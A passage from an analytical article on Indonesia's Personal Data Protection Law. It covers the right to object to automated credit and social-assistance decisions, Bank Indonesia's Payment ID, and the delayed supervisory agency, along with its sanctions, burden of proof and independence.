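| Measuring the growth of an industry | No, because it decides nothing about a person | None needed |
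| Helping a lender to assess a small business owner | Yes, if the lender's software decides alone | Probably none for a private lender |
| Choosing who receives social assistance | Yes, if software selects people without real review | Public interest in state administration |
| Blocking accounts linked to online gambling | Yes, if software blocks them by itself | Law enforcement or supervision of the payment system |

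Kartikoyono said that many small business owners cannot borrow because banks do not know their credit history, so the second use might help them. They would also keep their right to object to a private lender's decision. Someone who lost social assistance because of the same payment records might lose that right, although she would probably need it more.

The bank's promise of consent offers less protection than it appears to, because if the state invokes an exception under Article 15, people who agreed to let the system use their records might lose the right to withdraw consent, along with the right to object. Hasiando Manik, the bank's representative in North Kalimantan, also made the safeguard less clear by referring to consent from data owners "and authorities".

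On the day of the planned launch, he said that the bank was still testing the system, according to VOI's *BI Ensures Payment ID Is Still In Trial Stage* (2025). That is the project's last reported status. The bank had considered using Payment ID in a social assistance programme in Banyuwangi, East Java, from September 2025, but was waiting for government rules.

Djafar has made no known public comment on Payment ID. The limits he wanted in 2020 on the state's use of data would count against using payment records to select people for social assistance without their knowledge or agreement.

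## Who enforces the right

A person whose objection fails needs someone who can overrule the controller. Suppose the lender whose software turned down Sari's loan application also rejects her objection, or never answers it. The PDP Law lets her complain to the PDP agency and sue for compensation. But the agency does not exist yet, and the law's list of punishable breaches does not include violations of the right to object.

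### From the lender to the court

Sari should send the lender her objection in a way she can later prove. In the same message, she should ask for access to her data, which the lender must give her within 72 hours. If the data contain a mistake, such as someone else's unpaid debt, she has a second complaint, regardless of how the lender reached its decision.

Her next step would be a complaint to the agency. Article 60 of the law would let it summon the lender, demand documents, inspect its electronic systems and issue orders. The Implementing Regulation sets time limits for each stage, which PPC Land lists:

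| Stage | Limit in working days |
|---|---|
| First check of the complaint | 3 |
| Full examination | 14, plus up to 60 more |
| Decision on sanctions | 30 |
| Time for the lender to comply | 30 |

Sari could therefore wait 137 working days, or about six months. The lender can challenge a sanction in writing within 14 days. It must comply in the meantime, but it wins automatically if the agency does not answer within another 14 days. A new agency with few staff could lose good cases by missing that deadline.

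Sari can also go to court. Article 12 of the law gives people a right to compensation for violations in the processing of their data, and it does not require them to complain to the agency first. She would receive money only through a court award, because fines go to the state treasury. The lender might argue that ignoring an objection is not a violation "in the processing" of data. Her lawyer could reply that scoring her is processing, and that Article 10 is one of the rules that govern it.

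Courts have already applied other parts of the law. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026) counted at least 23 criminal cases, seven civil cases and six constitutional decisions by March 2026. The case it describes that is closest to automated decision-making is a suit that three former contract workers filed in West Jakarta in January. They accuse a company of checking their credit histories without consent or a basis in their contracts. The dispute is about whether the company was allowed to use the data at all, and the court had not ruled when the firm wrote. But the suit shows that people can sue over the use of their data as an ordinary civil wrong without waiting for the agency.

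No complaint or ruling under Article 10 is publicly known. People may have grievances that never became public, since there is no agency to receive complaints and the firm warns that courts may not have published every case.

For now, Sari may have more success complaining to the Financial Services Authority (OJK), which supervises licensed lenders and takes consumer complaints. OJK does not enforce Article 10, but lenders have good reason to respond to it because they need their licences. A family that loses social assistance can similarly try complaining to the Ombudsman.

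### The gap in the list of sanctions

Article 57 of the law lists the articles whose breach can lead to a warning, a temporary halt to processing, deletion of data or a fine. The list starts at Article 20, so it includes none of the earlier articles that set out people's rights. For most rights this makes little difference, because the law repeats them later as duties of the controller. For example, the rights to correct and access data have matching duties in Articles 30 and 32, which are both on the list.

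The law does not expressly require a controller to answer an objection made under Article 10 to an automated decision, so Article 57 provides no penalty for ignoring one.

Article 94 of the Implementing Regulation contains the duty, and the regulation has its own list of 36 articles that carry sanctions. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners write that the fines cover data subject rights. This suggests, but does not establish, that they cover Article 94. Even if they do, a lender could argue that the government had no power to make more breaches punishable, because Article 57 of the law lets it set only the procedure for imposing sanctions. The government could answer that Article 10 of the law required it to regulate objections, and that a duty without a penalty would achieve little. The lender seems to have the better argument, since a penalty normally needs a clear basis in a statute. The Supreme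 Court, which reviews regulations against statutes, would have to decide.

The agency could avoid the problem by using Article 49, which requires controllers to obey its orders and is on the law's list. It could order the lender to have an employee review Sari's application, and fine the lender if it refused. It could also punish a lender that had never done an impact assessment, but that would not get Sari's application reviewed.

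### How much a fine would cost

The maximum fine is 2 per cent of annual revenue or receipts. Revenue means gross income, not profit, so a start-up that loses money can still face a large fine. A lender with revenue of 500 billion rupiah could pay at most 10 billion.

Untari reports that the actual fine depends on factors including the harm, how long the breach lasted, the type of data, the number of people affected, how the breach came to light and how much the company cooperated. The agency must also consider the company's size, ability to pay and record of compliance. One ignored objection would probably lead to a small fine, while a lender that ignored thousands for a year would face a much larger one.

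The agency may also set the fine at zero. This is reasonable for a small cooperative that made an honest mistake and corrected it, but it lets a timid agency avoid imposing deserved fines. The agency must publish its sanction decisions, so outsiders could at least see how often it chose zero.

Percentage-based fines work badly for public bodies. The regulation's notes define revenue as economic benefits that flow in from an organisation's normal activities and increase its equity, a definition suited to company accounts. A ministry gets most of its money from the state budget. "Annual receipts" fits it better, but could mean its whole budget or only the fees it collects. For a ministry with a budget of 50 trillion rupiah and 10 billion in fees, the maximum fine would be 1 trillion rupiah if receipts include the whole budget, or 200 million if they include only fees.

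If a ministry were fined, it would pay the money into the treasury that funds it. A temporary halt to processing could be worse, because it might stop payments to every family in a programme. The agency would probably do more good by ordering the ministry to review the disputed decisions and publishing that order.

### Proving that software decided

Sari also has to show that no employee exercised judgement, because in an Indonesian civil case the person who asserts a fact ordinarily has to prove it. The lender, however, holds nearly all the evidence.

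Sari can collect some evidence herself that the decision was automated. A refusal that arrives within a minute on a Sunday night is hard to attribute to an employee. It also helps if other applicants received the same wording, or if the lender advertises instant decisions by software. This evidence is much weaker if an employee pressed "reject" the next morning. She would then need the lender's logs of how its employees handle applications.

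The Implementing Regulation requires controllers to keep records of their processing. As PPC Land and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners describe the requirements, these records need not show whether an employee reviewed a decision, but they must show how the controller has fulfilled people's rights, which might reveal a pattern of ignored objections. The impact assessment could be more useful, because a lender that wrote in it that its software decides alone would find that hard to deny later. The agency can demand the processing records, but the regulation gives Sari no similar power.

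In April 2026, four petitioners asked the Constitutional Court to review the provisions on the agency because the provisions set no deadline for creating it. According to the petition in Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 153/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026), the lawyers among them had nowhere to take clients' complaints and no findings from a supervisor to use as evidence. Petitioners have to show that a law harms them, which encourages exaggeration. One of the four said his master's thesis had lost its usefulness, but the lawyers' point about evidence is still convincing.

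A fairer rule would make the lender prove that a person decided. The regulation already requires controllers to prove that they obtained consent, and the same reasoning applies to human review, because the lender can easily record it. The reviewer's name and two sentences of reasons would usually be enough, though lenders might complain of extra paperwork.

Compensation also requires proof of loss. If an employee would have refused the loan too, Sari missed out on a proper review but may not have lost any money. If the employee would have approved it, she still has to show what her food stall would have earned with the loan, and that amount may be less than her lawyer's bill.

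### Djafar's case for an authority

Djafar also argued for a supervisory authority on the grounds that victims would struggle to prove their claims alone. He made this point to the news agency Antara in July 2021, while complaining that the public never received an accountable report on a leak, VOI reported. Even if a leak is public knowledge, he said, "it is not necessarily the data belonging to the plaintiff that leaked" and caused the loss. He wanted an authority that could carry out forensic investigations and give its findings to the court.

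Djafar was talking about leaks, but the argument applies well to automated decisions. In both cases the organisation holds the evidence, and one person's loss rarely justifies hiring an expert. Automated decisions would be harder to investigate, though, because logs can show that an employee opened a file but give only indirect evidence of whether she thought about it.

He returned to the subject in September 2021, after the leak from e-HAC, the Health Ministry's app. VOI's *Leaking E-HAC Application Data Is Evidence Of The Personal Data Protection Bill* reports that researchers at the company vpnMentor had found that sensitive data on about 1.3 million people was at risk. Djafar said that an authority was important for enforcing the new law. A Health Ministry official said that the government was investigating the leak from its own app.

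The e-HAC case supports the stronger claim that a body overseeing ministries must be independent of them. The law binds ministries as well as companies, so a supervisor inside a ministry might have to investigate its own minister. In 2021 the House wanted an independent authority, while the communications ministry wanted the authority within the ministry. When Djafar was quoted on the dispute that July, he said only that the two sides should find common ground. His examples support independence, but he did not make that argument explicitly in either of these reports. Both predate the final law, so neither gives his view of the agency the government has since designed.

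### An agency under the President

The law settled the dispute by giving the decision to the President. Under Article 58, he establishes the agency, which answers to him, and a presidential regulation sets out the details. A draft of the regulation became public at the end of February 2026. According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, the agency would stand outside the ministries but report to the President through the communications ministry. The President would appoint its head, who would have three deputies, for policy, dispute resolution and enforcement.

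At first, the agency would use staff and resources from the ministry's data protection unit. This would let the agency start work immediately, and moving the unit's staff into it would prevent two parts of the government from doing the same job. The law firm adds that the ministry would have no authority to supervise the agency's operations. In July, Prayoga (2026) reported in *Otoritas Pelindungan Data Pribadi Segera Dibentuk, Komdigi Pastikan Lembaga Independen* that the ministry had also promised the agency would be independent.

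The agency is probably independent enough for Sari's case, because neither the President nor the ministry has an obvious interest in protecting her lender. Its independence is more doubtful for a family that the Ministry of Social Affairs has removed from its registry, because the agency's head would have to rule against a minister appointed by the same President.

A reasonable argument for making the agency answer to the President is that it can interrupt public services by halting a ministry's processing, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that. But this accountability doesn't require letting the President dismiss the agency's head over an unwelcome decision. The GDPR requires supervisory authorities to act with complete independence and allows the dismissal of their members only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct. Similar protection in Indonesia would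 matter more than whether the agency's reports pass through the ministry.

### The wait for the agency

The government began drafting the presidential regulation in late 2022. According to Harian Jogja, the President gave formal permission to proceed on 4 March 2025, a committee of ministries discussed the draft until September, and the Law Ministry began checking it against other legislation in October.

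An Indonesian journal article, *Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026), attributed the deadlock over forming the data protection agency to the lack of a government regulation on matters such as its structure and funding. This can be only part of the explanation, because the Implementing Regulation arrived in July 2026 and the agency was still not set up. In August, according to PPC Land, the presidential regulation was expected in about two months. On 29 October, the think tank CIPS was still urging the government to get an independent authority working, Prayoga (2026) reported in *CIPS Desak Pemerintah Operasikan Otoritas Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi*.

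On 4 November, Muchtarul Huda, a director at the communications ministry, said the final draft was with the President. The ministry still supervises data protection and has prepared a task force to manage the handover. No later announcement is known.

The ministry can investigate incidents, but the law gives the agency the power to impose administrative sanctions. Breaches of the Implementing Regulation become punishable on 16 January 2027, but the agency may not exist by then. Raditya Kosasih, a board member of the Indonesian association of data protection practitioners (APPDI), said in October that companies should not use the missing agency as a reason to delay (Untari, 2026, *APPDI Ingatkan Perusahaan Cermati Aturan Transfer Data ke Eropa*). He is right about the law, since the duties do not depend on the agency's existence. Waiting could also lead to a larger fine, because the length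 of a breach counts towards it, although it is unsettled whether the agency may punish conduct that predates its creation.
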